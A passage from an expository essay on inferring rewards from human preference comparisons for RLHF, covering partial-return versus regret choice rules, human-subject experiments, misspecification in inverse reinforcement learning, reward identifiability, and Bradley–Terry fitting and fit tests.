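Under the partial return rule, a viewer has a 73% chance of preferring the car that is about to crash, because nothing bad has happened to it yet. Under the regret rule, the viewer almost always prefers the escape, as most people surely would. An investigator who saw people prefer the escape, but assumed they were comparing partial returns, would have to explain their preference by assigning a reward to scraping walls or a penalty to driving fast in the open.

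When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues measure regret by the quality of the decision. Let Q*(s, a) be the average total reward from taking action a in situation s and behaving as well as possible afterwards. The regret of a step is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), and a segment's regret is the sum over its steps. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has one chance in a thousand of paying 100. Buying it loses 0.9 on average, so its regret is 0.9 whether the ticket wins or loses. The partial return is 99 for a winning ticket and −1 for a losing one. People might reasonably judge either the decision or the outcome, and Knox and colleagues suspect that instructions and screen design can influence which one they judge.

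The two rules agree if both segments start in the same situation, both run to the end of the task and nothing is random, because V*(start) then cancels and V*(end) is zero. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if nothing follows them, so the choice of rule hardly matters for the usual comparisons of chatbot answers. It matters more for two half-finished attempts at a long programming task, where a viewer may care more about the state of the code than about what the program has achieved so far.

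### Testing the two quantities on people

It is hard to test a choice rule when the reward is unknown, because a wrong reward can make up for a wrong rule. Knox and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching people the reward. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to judge the driving of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The workers saw the rewards as dollar amounts. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and either ended the trip. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The workers also practised driving the van themselves.

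Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers discarded the data of anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

The researchers scored each rule by its average penalty on answers not used for fitting. They gave each rule the true reward and fitted only a scaling factor, which serves as the inverse temperature.

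| Choice rule | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing, with 50% for each segment | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted the answers better than partial return, although neither rule predicted them well. Regret's loss of 0.57 corresponds to a typical probability of 57% for the person's actual answer, compared with 54% for partial return. Some of the loss was unavoidable because people could also answer "same". That answer counted as half a vote for each segment, and no rule can achieve a loss below 0.69 on such a pair.

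Among pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount, people still tended to favour the segment that left the van in a better position relative to its start. Partial return does not explain this tendency, which had a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

Knox and colleagues then hid the reward and tried to recover it from the answers under each rule. They worked out the best driving for each recovered reward and scored it by the true reward. With about 180 or more preferences, both rules always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret rule's driving usually scored slightly higher. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret rule led to near-optimal driving more often. Its main advantage in this task was therefore that it needed fewer preferences.

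The comparison favoured partial return in one respect. The researchers collected a second batch of preferences only to help it, because with the first batch alone it produced worse driving than choosing moves at random. They also proved that an unlimited number of preferences that follow the regret rule is always enough to determine the best behaviour, which is not always true of partial return.

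The evidence from people comes from a single task, in which the researchers taught participants the reward. Someone who has just learned that a coin is worth a dollar may compare segments differently from someone judging by their own tastes. The regret rule also assumes that people can recognise good behaviour, which is harder in an unfamiliar field. Using the rule takes a lot of computation, because the best behaviour changes whenever the candidate reward changes. Knox and colleagues handled this with an approximation, for a reward with just six features.

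Choosing the wrong quantity can also change what the inferred number means. Suppose people answer by regret, but the investigator fits partial return. The fitted reward for each step can then match the answers by equalling the negative of that step's regret. The investigator will treat this number as a reward, though it measures how good each action was compared with the best one available. A driver who takes the best available action in a terrible position will score zero, the same as one who cruises along an empty road.

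### Teaching people to follow the rule

Researchers usually change the rule to fit how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (revised April 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to make people's answers fit the rule. They aimed to change only how people turn their rewards into answers, not the rewards themselves. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training AI systems on human judgments.

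They used the same delivery game and again taught everyone the reward. In one experiment, with about 40 people per group, the screen displayed each segment's partial return or its regret. In another, with 10 people per group, participants learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised using it to answer, with feedback. Other participants received the same training, then judged segments from a different game, about a spaceship. In a further experiment, with 9 people per group, they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

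The table gives the percentage of answers that matched those of a perfectly consistent chooser following the rule.

| Intervention | Rule | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Quantity on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
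| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Even without intervention, people's answers fit regret better than partial return, which supports the earlier finding but left the regret interventions less room to improve the fit. In the new game, participants trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on partial return, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to fatigue.

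Changing the question had weaker effects in a version of the game with random teleportation, where a good decision can turn out badly. The question about decision-making lowered agreement with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people count both the rewards received and the van's final position, including the effects of luck. Instead, it made their answers fit the regret rule significantly better.

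The groups were small, and the researchers excluded many people for failing comprehension or attention checks. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The people left in each group may therefore have differed in more than their training.

Better agreement with a rule did not always produce a better reward. Training people on regret helped Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recover a reward that led to good driving, but training people on partial return made the recovered reward worse than the control group's. The researchers conclude that all their training improved the learned rewards, but their own summary table contradicts this. They attribute the poor partial-return result to a shortage of comparisons in which one trip ends early, and adding 50 artificial comparisons of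 this kind improved the results.

It is debatable whether such training measures a preference or creates one. One argument that it measures a preference is that every experiment has to tell people what to judge. Thurstone's observers had to know whether they were judging an object's weight or its size, but that instruction did not create their sense of weight. Similarly, a viewer who can judge either a driver's decisions or the outcome needs to know which one the investigator wants judged.

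But training changed the question that participants answered. Those in the partial return group had to say which path had the highest "score so far", a sum with a correct answer, rather than which path they preferred. Asked afterwards how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, they gave an average of 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The regret group gave an average of 6.3 for its own rule. Many in the partial return group apparently calculated the score without fully agreeing that it showed which path was better.

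Training people to follow the rule is harmless if the investigator wants only the rewards of individual steps and knows that people have them. The people in these experiments had such rewards because the researchers supplied them. Outside the laboratory, a person may have no settled reward for each step, yet training would still produce orderly answers. A good fit would then show that the training had worked, but it would not be evidence that the rule describes how the person chooses. The same applies to a chatbot whose instructions tell it how to compare options.

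A useful test would be to teach similar groups of people different rules, in a task where nobody has taught them the reward, and see whether their answers imply the same reward. If they do, the training has probably changed only how people report the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting answers under several rules for a different reason, to get different information from each. Answers based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while answers based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

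### When the rule is slightly wrong

No chooser will follow any of these rules exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this need not matter to someone who only wants to imitate an agent's behaviour, but matters a great deal to someone who wants to know the agent's preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an agent's actions in an environment rather than from its answers to comparisons, but its most common rule, the Boltzmann rule, is closely related to Bradley–Terry. Under the Boltzmann rule, the log-odds of taking action a rather than action b in state s equal β(Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b)).

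Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked what an investigator with unlimited data would infer by assuming one rule when the agent follows another. If the investigator assumes the Boltzmann rule, the inferred reward will have the same optimal behaviour as the true reward, whatever the exact shape of the noise, as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Assuming that the agent always acts optimally is much riskier, because any departure from optimal behaviour can then make the inferred reward wrong.

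A stricter standard requires the inferred reward to rank all ways of behaving correctly, including mixtures of good and bad outcomes. An inference that assumes the Boltzmann rule can meet this standard with the wrong inverse temperature, but not with any other error in the rule. For example, suppose someone picks A over B 98% of the time and B over C 73.1% of the time, and we want to predict whether they would choose B for certain or a gamble with a 22% chance of A and a 78% chance of C. If we set C's reward to zero, the logistic rule gives B a reward of 1.00 and A a reward of 4.89, so the gamble is worth 1.08 on average and beats B. The normal rule gives B 0.62 and A 2.67, so the gamble is worth 0.59 and B wins. The two rules rank the three options in the same order but give opposite predictions about the gamble.

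Skalse and Abate also proved that nearly every natural rule can fail even the weaker standard if the investigator is wrong about how actions change the environment or about the discount rate, which sets how much less a delayed reward counts. This result concerns exact agreement, and they expected small mistakes of this kind to have small effects. They returned to the question in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), this time measuring how far apart two rewards are. Ordinary distance is unsuitable because it can be large between rewards that rank everything identically, such as (2, 1, 0) and (20, 10, 0), and very small between rewards that rank everything in the opposite order, such as (0.02, 0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01, 0.02). Using a measure that avoids this problem, they concluded that very mild errors in the rule can lead to very large errors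 in the reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they also begin with a worst case. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the investigator assumes but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. They do this by changing the person's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the observed actions. This barely affects the person's overall behaviour, but it affects every action the investigator uses to infer the reward. Hong and colleagues think a person's deviations are unlikely to coincide with the observed actions in this way in practice, which seems right.

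Large errors can also arise in less contrived cases. Suppose a chooser flips a coin on 10% of comparisons and the investigator assumes the plain logistic rule. For any given reward gap, the choice probabilities under the two rules differ by at most five percentage points. A true gap of 1.13 looks like 1.00, which is a small error. But a true gap of 5 looks like 2.8, and no gap, however large, can look bigger than 2.94.

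Whether this error in the rule counts as slight depends on the measure. Hong and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives a lot of weight to choices that the assumed rule treats as nearly impossible. In the example, the divergence is 0.002 at a gap of 1.13 and 0.30 at a gap of 10, so by this measure the rule is badly wrong in the same cases where it gives bad answers.

Their main positive result is that the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the average of the same divergence between the true and assumed rules. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of the observed choices falls as the reward moves away from its best-fitting value. The result requires c to be positive throughout the range of possible rewards, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, a further rise must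 not make it more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, and Skalse and Abate object that nobody has shown how often it is met.

The guarantee can be weak even where it holds. For a single comparison under the logistic rule, the curvature is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for an even choice and 0.02 for a 98% choice. If the possible gaps include ones large enough to produce a 98% choice, 2/c rises from 8 to about 100. The bound is loosest for lopsided choices, which gave the poorest estimates even when the rule was right.

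In simulations, Hong and colleagues gave artificial agents biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence in their control over events. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the divergence between the assumed rule and the agents' actual behaviour. In similar simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that wrongly assuming the Boltzmann rule harmed reward inference much more than the irrational behaviour itself did. One of their simulated people is short-sighted and heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too far ahead to notice. An investigator who assumes the Boltzmann rule concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one.

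Hong and colleagues also tested their optimistic conclusion on 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then used the imitated behaviour to infer where the players were trying to land. As the researchers gradually moved their rule from near-perfect play towards the imitation, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but the reward had only one unknown number, and the researchers could improve their rule because they already had a model of how the players behaved when the goal was known. An investigator who has only the choices can't tell which way to adjust the rule.

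## What choices reveal when the rule is right

An investigator who knows the exact choice rule and can repeat every comparison as often as necessary still faces the identification problem, which is whether the agent's choices determine its reward. The reward is identifiable if they do, at least up to differences that do not matter for the intended use.

### No zero point and no unit

Choices depend only on differences in reward, so comparisons set no zero point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers should judge a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons and by the behaviour it leads to, and should not read its raw score as an absolute utility. Without a zero point, comparisons also can't show whether a chooser likes something. If a chatbot's choices among three tasks fit rewards of 2, 1 and 0, it may like all three tasks or dislike all three. The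 investigator could add "no task" as an option and measure the other rewards against it, but this assumes that doing nothing is neutral for the chatbot.

Sometimes choices leave several zero points undetermined. If raters compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, adding 100 to the reward of every poem changes none of the choice probabilities. *ResponseRank* (2025) applies this classical result to reward models, whose scores are comparable only between answers or features connected by similar training comparisons. Raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt, so a legal letter that scores 2 may still be better work than a recipe that scores 5. No rater chose between them, so their relative scores depend on how the network happens to generalise.

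Choices do not determine the unit of reward either. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for options A, B and C at an inverse temperature of 1 give the same choice probabilities as rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 at an inverse temperature of 2. But the ratios between reward gaps are the same in both cases, with the gap between A and C twice the gap between B and C.

Consistency alone cannot show which of two people has the stronger preference. Suppose Ann picks A over C 88% of the time and Ben does so 62% of the time. If both have an inverse temperature of 1, Ann's reward gap is 2 and Ben's is 0.5. But if Ben is reading in a hurry and his inverse temperature is 0.1, his gap is 5 and his preference is stronger than Ann's. Swait and Louviere (1993) warned marketing researchers about this problem in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*. In their models, the scale of the fitted utilities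 is inversely related to the variance of the errors, so two groups with identical preferences can have different fitted utilities.

A developer can change how strong a chatbot's preferences appear by adjusting the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the language model picks its next word. If the model answers a comparison with the single word "A" or "B", halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of "A" over "B". The fitted reward gaps double too, although the network has not changed.

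The problem gets worse if the noise differs between options. For example, people may agree closely about a factual answer but disagree widely about a joke. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer its own average reward and standard deviation, and proves that comparisons alone cannot determine both. It proposes also collecting data on the probability that an answer's value exceeds each of two fixed thresholds.

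For example, suppose we place "acceptable" at 0 and "excellent" at 1. If an answer counts as acceptable 84% of the time and excellent 50% of the time, the normal curve implies an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If another answer counts as acceptable 98% of the time and excellent 50%, its average is also 1 but its standard deviation is about 0.5. The two thresholds supply the missing zero and unit. To compare two raters this way, though, we would have to assume that both mean the same thing by "acceptable" and "excellent".

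### Which step earned the reward

When behaviour takes several steps, choices may also not reveal which step the agent values. For example, two rewards might explain the choices of a commuter who can reach the office through a park or by tram.

| Step | Reward X | Reward Y |
|---|---|---|
| Home to park | 3 | 0 |
| Park to office | 0 | 3 |
| Home to tram stop | 2 | 2 |
| Tram stop to office | 0 | 0 |

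The trip through the park is worth 3 and the tram trip is worth 2 under both rewards, so we cannot distinguish X from Y by comparing whole trips. But the commuter enjoys walking to the park under X, and walking from the park to the office under Y.

Rewards X and Y differ by potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every situation s, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by taking action a as follows:

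R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount rate, which is 1 if later rewards count in full, and the potential Φ is zero wherever the task ends. X becomes Y if γ is 1, the park has a potential of −3 and every other place has a potential of zero. The reward for walking to the park then falls by 3, and the reward for walking from the park rises by 3.

A potential works like altitude. If a hiker earns a point for each metre climbed and loses one for each metre descended, every route from the same valley to the same peak earns the same extra points. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state that in tasks without discounting, the added rewards around any closed loop must sum to zero. Otherwise an agent could gain reward by repeating the loop. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping with a potential never changes the best behaviour, and that no other change to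 the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, is guaranteed to preserve that behaviour unless we know more about the environment.

Shaping is harmless if the goal is to advise the commuter on how to get to work, but it makes it much harder to find out what the commuter values, because it can move value between ends and means. A person who saves for years and then travels may enjoy having the money or enjoy the trip. An AI agent that always gathers information before answering may value the information for its own sake or only as a means to the answer.

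### How much different comparisons determine

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which rewards remain possible after unlimited choices of various kinds. They assumed that people compare partial returns and that the investigator knows the discount rate and, for logistic choices, the inverse temperature. A trajectory, unlike a segment, is a whole course of behaviour from a permitted starting point.

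| What the chooser compares | Noise | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of any length | Logistic | Nothing |
| Whole trajectories | Logistic | Shaping |
| Segments of any length | None | Scale, and sometimes much more |
| Whole trajectories | None | At least shaping and scale |
| Lotteries over whole trajectories | None | Shaping and scale |

The table leaves out steps that can never happen, since no choice can reveal their rewards. For whole trajectories, the potential must also have the same value at every starting point, because otherwise the shaping would raise the total reward of trajectories from some starting points relative to others.

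The proof of the first result compares a single step with an empty segment, in which nothing happens and the reward is zero. If the chooser prefers the step with probability P, the step's reward is log(P/(1 − P))/β, where β is the known inverse temperature. If β is 1, a step that people prefer to nothing 73% of the time has a reward of about 1. The empty segment supplies the zero point that was missing before, and β supplies the unit, so an investigator who doesn't know β still can't determine the reward's scale.

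The comparison is a little strange in practice, because a viewer would have to watch a clip of nothing and value it at exactly zero. Ordinary segments are also informative. If the commuter compares the walk to the park with the walk to the tram stop, ignoring the rest of each trip, they pick the park 73% of the time under reward X and 12% under reward Y.

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. An agent might choose between a certain tram ride and an even chance of a walk through the park or a wait in the rain. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a consistent agent's preferences between lotteries determine its utilities except for an added constant and the choice of unit. For sequences of actions, the constant becomes potential shaping. Skalse and Abate later proved that even knowing the agent's preferences over all possible lotteries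 would leave shaping and scale undetermined.

### Why mistakes are informative

According to these results, an investigator can learn more from a chooser who makes mistakes than from one who never does. As with Thurstone's scale, this is because how often the choices reverse indicates the size of the gap between two rewards. If the chooser never makes a mistake, the investigator learns only the order of the rewards, and the gap between A and C could be 0.01 or 1,000.

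Consistent choosers can reveal the size of their rewards in other ways. Someone who prefers three coffees to a cake, but the cake to two coffees, values the cake at between two and three coffees, provided that each coffee is worth as much as the last. Skalse and colleagues use the same idea in an example with two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 1 + γ. Taking the smaller reward twice is worth as much as taking the larger one once, so a chooser who is indifferent between these options reveals the ratio of the two rewards. In another example, only one step has any reward and it can happen only once, so it can't be compared with any other reward. The noiseless choices then show only that this step is worth more than zero.

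An investigator can infer the size of reward differences from an agent's error rates only if they know how noise affects its choices. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results depend heavily on the precise form of this noise.

Developers who know which answers people prefer, but not by how much, can choose the worse chatbot. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) describe a chatbot that corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while its rival gives slightly better answers to two other prompts, with each improvement worth 0.2. The rival wins on two of the three prompts but is much worse overall. They prove that no training method that uses only the order of people's preferences can always find the best available model, because these trade-offs depend on the size of each improvement.

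Whitfill and Slocum do not trust the preference sizes that the logistic rule extracts from choice rates. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both choice rates are close to 100%, though the second preference matters far more. If the rule were exactly right, enough data would show a difference between the two rates. But the example is better read as a reason to doubt the rule, because a mistake may be easy to notice without being important.

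Another objection is that most datasets contain only one comparison of any two answers, so no choice rate is available. This problem is less serious, because a reward model can combine evidence from many similar pairs.

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay for the better answer. Five people gave figures for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. A model trained on these payments predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices, though some advantage was to be expected because the second model had seen no payments. The payments also don't establish how strongly different people care. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each person's figures by that person's standard deviation, which in effect assumes that everyone cares equally overall.

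### A gamble worth taking, or not

Knox and colleagues give a simple case in which knowing the order of the outcomes is not enough to determine the best choice. An agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble with a 50% chance of losing 10 and a 50% chance of winning. If the win is worth 11, the gamble averages 0.5 and the agent should take it. If the win is worth 9, it averages −0.5 and the agent should play safe.

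Suppose a viewer compares clips of the three outcomes by partial return and makes no mistakes. The viewer prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, whether the win is worth 11 or 9, so even an unlimited number of these answers would not tell the investigator which action is best.

Under logistic noise with an inverse temperature of 1, the two cases produce different choice probabilities. In 60,000 answers, the viewer would mistakenly prefer the safe outcome to the win about once on average if the win is worth 11, and about seven times if it is worth 9. This difference is detectable only in principle, because if the viewer flipped a coin on just one comparison in a thousand, that would add about 30 mistakes.

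Better questions would help more than extra answers. If the investigator could offer other outcomes between the safe one and the win, each worth about 1 more than the last, the chooser would often make mistakes between neighbouring outcomes, and the rate of mistakes would indicate the size of each gap. Estimating the value of the win by adding up eleven such gaps would take about 2,500 answers for a standard error of 0.5. Offering the gamble itself would be easier still. A chooser who values the gamble at its average and follows the logistic rule would prefer it to playing safe 62% of the time if the win is worth 11, and 38% of the time if it is worth 9. Fifty answers would usually be enough to tell these two values apart.

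A viewer who judges by regret is in effect already comparing lotteries, because regret depends on the decision rather than its outcome. If the win is worth 11, gambling has a regret of zero whether it succeeds or fails, and playing safe has a regret of 0.5. The viewer therefore prefers a clip of a losing gamble to a clip of playing safe 62% of the time. This helps the investigator, but it requires the viewer to be unusually detached.

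Knox and colleagues proved that regret always identifies the best behaviour, and the example illustrates why. Unlimited comparisons are enough to identify the segments with zero regret, which together contain the best actions in every situation. With or without noise, the argument requires only that the viewer picks the segment with less regret more than half the time and is equally likely to pick either of two segments with equal regret.

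Knowing the best behaviour is not enough to know the reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that potential shaping leaves the regret of every action unchanged. In the commuting example, each leg of the park trip has zero regret and walking to the tram stop has a regret of 1 under both X and Y. Comparisons based on regret therefore could not show which part of the walk the commuter enjoys, however many were collected. A single comparison of partial returns could reveal this if it were repeated often enough.

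### Tasks that can end early

Partial return has another weakness, which also affects noisy choices. Suppose an agent receives −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, so it should hurry. Adding 2 to the reward for each step changes this to +1, and the agent should now avoid the goal for as long as it can. But the additions cancel in any comparison of two segments of equal length. Two segments of two steps each are worth −2 and −2 under the first reward and 2 and 2 under the second, and the viewer chooses each one half the time in both cases.

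If every attempt at a task lasts equally long, the constant does no harm, because it adds the same amount to each attempt. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason researchers often force tasks to have a fixed length. But the constant matters when the agent can finish early. For example, a developer who compares ten-step clips of an AI agent writing software could fit a reward that teaches the agent to keep working on a finished program.

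The ambiguity disappears if the viewer can compare clips of different lengths. A viewer prefers a one-step clip to a two-step clip 73% of the time if each step is worth −1, and 27% of the time if each is worth +1. Clips that end early have the same effect if the investigator fixes the reward after the end at zero, because the added constant then applies to fewer steps. This is why Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got better partial-return results after adding such comparisons.

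Knox and colleagues say that partial return can fail to identify even the best behaviour, while Skalse and colleagues say that logistic comparisons of segments identify the whole reward. These results are compatible because Knox and colleagues require the two segments to have equal length, as is usual in practice, while Skalse and colleagues allow any two segments, including an empty one.

Noiseless choices between segments of equal length can also fail to reveal the best action, even in a task with no randomness. Suppose an agent can give up for a penalty of 3 or finish a job in two more steps. If each step carries a penalty of 1, the agent should finish, for a total penalty of 2. If each step carries a penalty of 2, finishing carries a total penalty of 4 and the agent should give up. Someone who compares single steps without error prefers a step of work to giving up in both cases, so their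 choices don't reveal whether the agent should finish. Knox and colleagues show how to construct a similar task for segments of any fixed length.

Skalse and colleagues assume the discount rate is known, but Knox and colleagues point out that comparisons of one-step segments by partial return reveal nothing about it. Suppose such comparisons show that one step is worth 1 and another is worth 3. An agent choosing between 1 now and 3 one step later should wait if its discount rate is 0.9, since the later reward is then worth 2.7, but not if the rate is 0.2, since it is then worth only 0.6. Knox and colleagues note that developers of language models usually treat each answer as a single step. This is harmless if nothing follows the answer, but not if the developers want the model to plan over a long conversation.

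### Which ambiguities matter for which use

An ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same conclusion. Predicting a reader's next choice between A and B requires neither a zero point nor a unit. Determining whether Ann cares more than Ben requires a common unit, and determining what the commuter enjoys requires ruling out reward shaping.

Finding the best behaviour in the environment that produced the data is a fairly undemanding use of an inferred reward. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most of the data sources they studied are enough for this, though noiseless comparisons of segments are a notable exception. Ranking all the ways an agent could behave is harder. If a commuter who always acts optimally walks through the park every day, an investigator learns that the park is better than the tram and the bus, but not whether the tram is better than the bus.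 Skalse and Abate show that data from optimal agents almost always leaves this gap. An agent that follows the Boltzmann rule reveals the whole ranking because it sometimes takes the tram and sometimes the bus, but takes the worse one less often.

These guarantees apply only while the environment stays the same. Behaviour usually reveals the average reward of an action, and many combinations of outcomes have the same average. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent that tries to go right on a slippery grid is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One possible reward gives 3 for moving straight right and 0 for either diagonal. A second gives −3 for moving straight right and 3 for either diagonal. Trying to go right is worth 1 on average under both, so the agent behaves the same way. If the grid is dry, the agent always moves straight,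 and going right is worth 3 under the first reward and −3 under the second.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this example. If an action's outcome probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, then for any number, some reward fits all the behaviour in the old environment and gives the action that number as its average reward in the new one. Skalse and Abate strengthened the result by showing that, even when the environments differ only slightly, two rewards that fit the same data can rank behaviour in the new environment in exactly opposite orders.

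This result describes the worst case, and a small change causes a reversal only if the rewards are extreme. Suppose an agent's behaviour shows that the gamble from the earlier example is worth 0.5 on average when the chance of winning is 50%. If that chance rises to 51%, the gamble becomes bad only if the agent values losing over 50 more than winning. An investigator who can rule out such tastes can still be confident that the gamble is good at the new odds. The theorem also assumes that reward depends on how an action turns out. Skalse and colleagues point out that this kind of ambiguity disappears if reward depends only on the situation and the action, as many researchers assume.

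Shaping causes a separate problem if the new use involves a different discount rate. Rewards X and Y both favour the park when later rewards count in full. If a reward one step later counts for half, the tram is worth 2 under both, but the park is worth 3 under X and 1.5 under Y, so Y now favours the tram. Skalse and Abate prove that no method that leaves shaping undetermined can guarantee the right behaviour at a new discount rate, except where actions don't affect what happens next.

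The kind of comparison therefore matters a lot if the reward has to work in other environments. Comparisons based on regret identify the best behaviour in the original environment, but the transfer theorem applies to them because they reveal only how good each decision was on average. Logistic comparisons of segments by partial return can reveal the reward of each outcome, and that reward stays valid when the odds change, as long as the new environment contains no outcomes that were impossible before. Investigators who can observe only behaviour can instead watch the same agent in several environments, as Skalse and colleagues suggest. Watching the agent on dry ground would distinguish the two grid rewards, because an agent with the first would go right and an agent with the second would go left.

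## Fitting a reward and testing whether one reward fits

The results on unlimited data assume that some set of rewards produced the choices through a given rule. With real data, an investigator has to estimate the rewards from a limited number of choices, then check whether any set of rewards could have produced those choices under that rule. The check needs its own calculation, because fitting software returns a set of rewards even when none could have produced the choices.

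### Maximum likelihood

Suppose a reader compares each pair of answers 100 times, picking A over B 73 times, B over C 73 times and A over C 88 times. The likelihood of a proposed set of rewards is the probability that a chooser with those rewards would produce this record. Taking logarithms turns it into a sum over pairs:

log L = Σ [w_ij log σ(r_i − r_j) + w_ji log σ(r_j − r_i)]

where w_ij is the number of times the reader picked i over j. Maximum-likelihood fitting chooses the rewards that make this sum as large as possible, which is the same as minimising the penalty that developers use to train reward models. Equal rewards for all three answers give a log-likelihood of −208. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give −153, and no other rewards do noticeably better.

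At the best fit, the predicted number of picks for each answer equals the actual number. For example, the reader picked A in 161 of 200 comparisons, and rewards of 2, 1 and 0 predict 161.2. The log-likelihood has a single peak, so a computer can find the best fit by moving uphill from any starting point.

If the reader had picked A every time, the best-fitting gap would again be infinite. The estimates can also be finite but poor if too few comparisons connect one group of options to another. Suppose the only link between poems and recipes is ten comparisons of one poem with one recipe, and each is chosen five times. The standard error of the gap between those two is then about 0.6. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) reports simulations in which poorly connected comparisons reliably led to inaccurate rankings, though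 good connections did not guarantee accurate ones.

### Whether the loops close

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds around any closed loop of comparisons must sum to zero. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

and every reward cancels. The reader's log-odds are 0.99 for A over B, 0.99 for B over C and −1.99 for C over A, which sum to zero apart from rounding.

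*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that the condition is also sufficient when the comparisons connect all the options. We can give one option, the reference, a reward of zero and define every other option's reward as the sum of the log-odds along a path of comparisons from that option to the reference. If two paths gave different sums, following one out and the other back would make a loop with a nonzero total. So when all loops sum to zero, all paths from an option to the reference give the same sum, and the rewards reproduce every log-odds exactly.

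The number of independent loops is the number of compared pairs, minus the number of options, plus one. Bradley's taste test compared five pairs drawn from four products, so it had two loops and therefore two degrees of freedom for detecting a poor fit. If nobody had compared A with C, there would be no loop, and some reward would match the percentages, whatever they were. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) prove the corresponding result for comparisons scored on a continuous scale. Without closed loops, their tests cannot detect misfit, however much data there is.

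For the reader who picks A over B, B over C and A over C each 73% of the time, the loop sum is 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.99 = 0.99. With 100 comparisons per pair, the sum has a standard error of about 0.39, so if the model were right, a sum this far from zero would occur about 1% of the time. With 20 comparisons per pair, the standard error would be 0.87, and the same sum could easily occur by chance.

A nonzero loop sum is evidence against the combination of a single reward and the logistic rule, so the rule may be wrong even if a single reward fits. The chooser who flips a coin on 10% of comparisons has rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and follows the logistic rule on the other 90%. Their choice rates are 70.8% for A over B, 70.8% for B over C and 84.3% for A over C. The loop sum is therefore about 0.09, and a large enough experiment would reject the Bradley–Terry model. A cycle of majorities,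 like the one in the traveller's hotel choices, is much stronger evidence against a single reward, because no assignment of rewards can produce one under any rule that picks the better option more than half the time.

### What the fit returns when the loops do not close

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit then returns the Bradley–Terry distribution closest to the actual choice probabilities, whatever those are. They measure distance for each pair by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual and fitted probabilities, then average over pairs, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The fitted rewards therefore depend on which questions the investigator asked, even with unlimited data.

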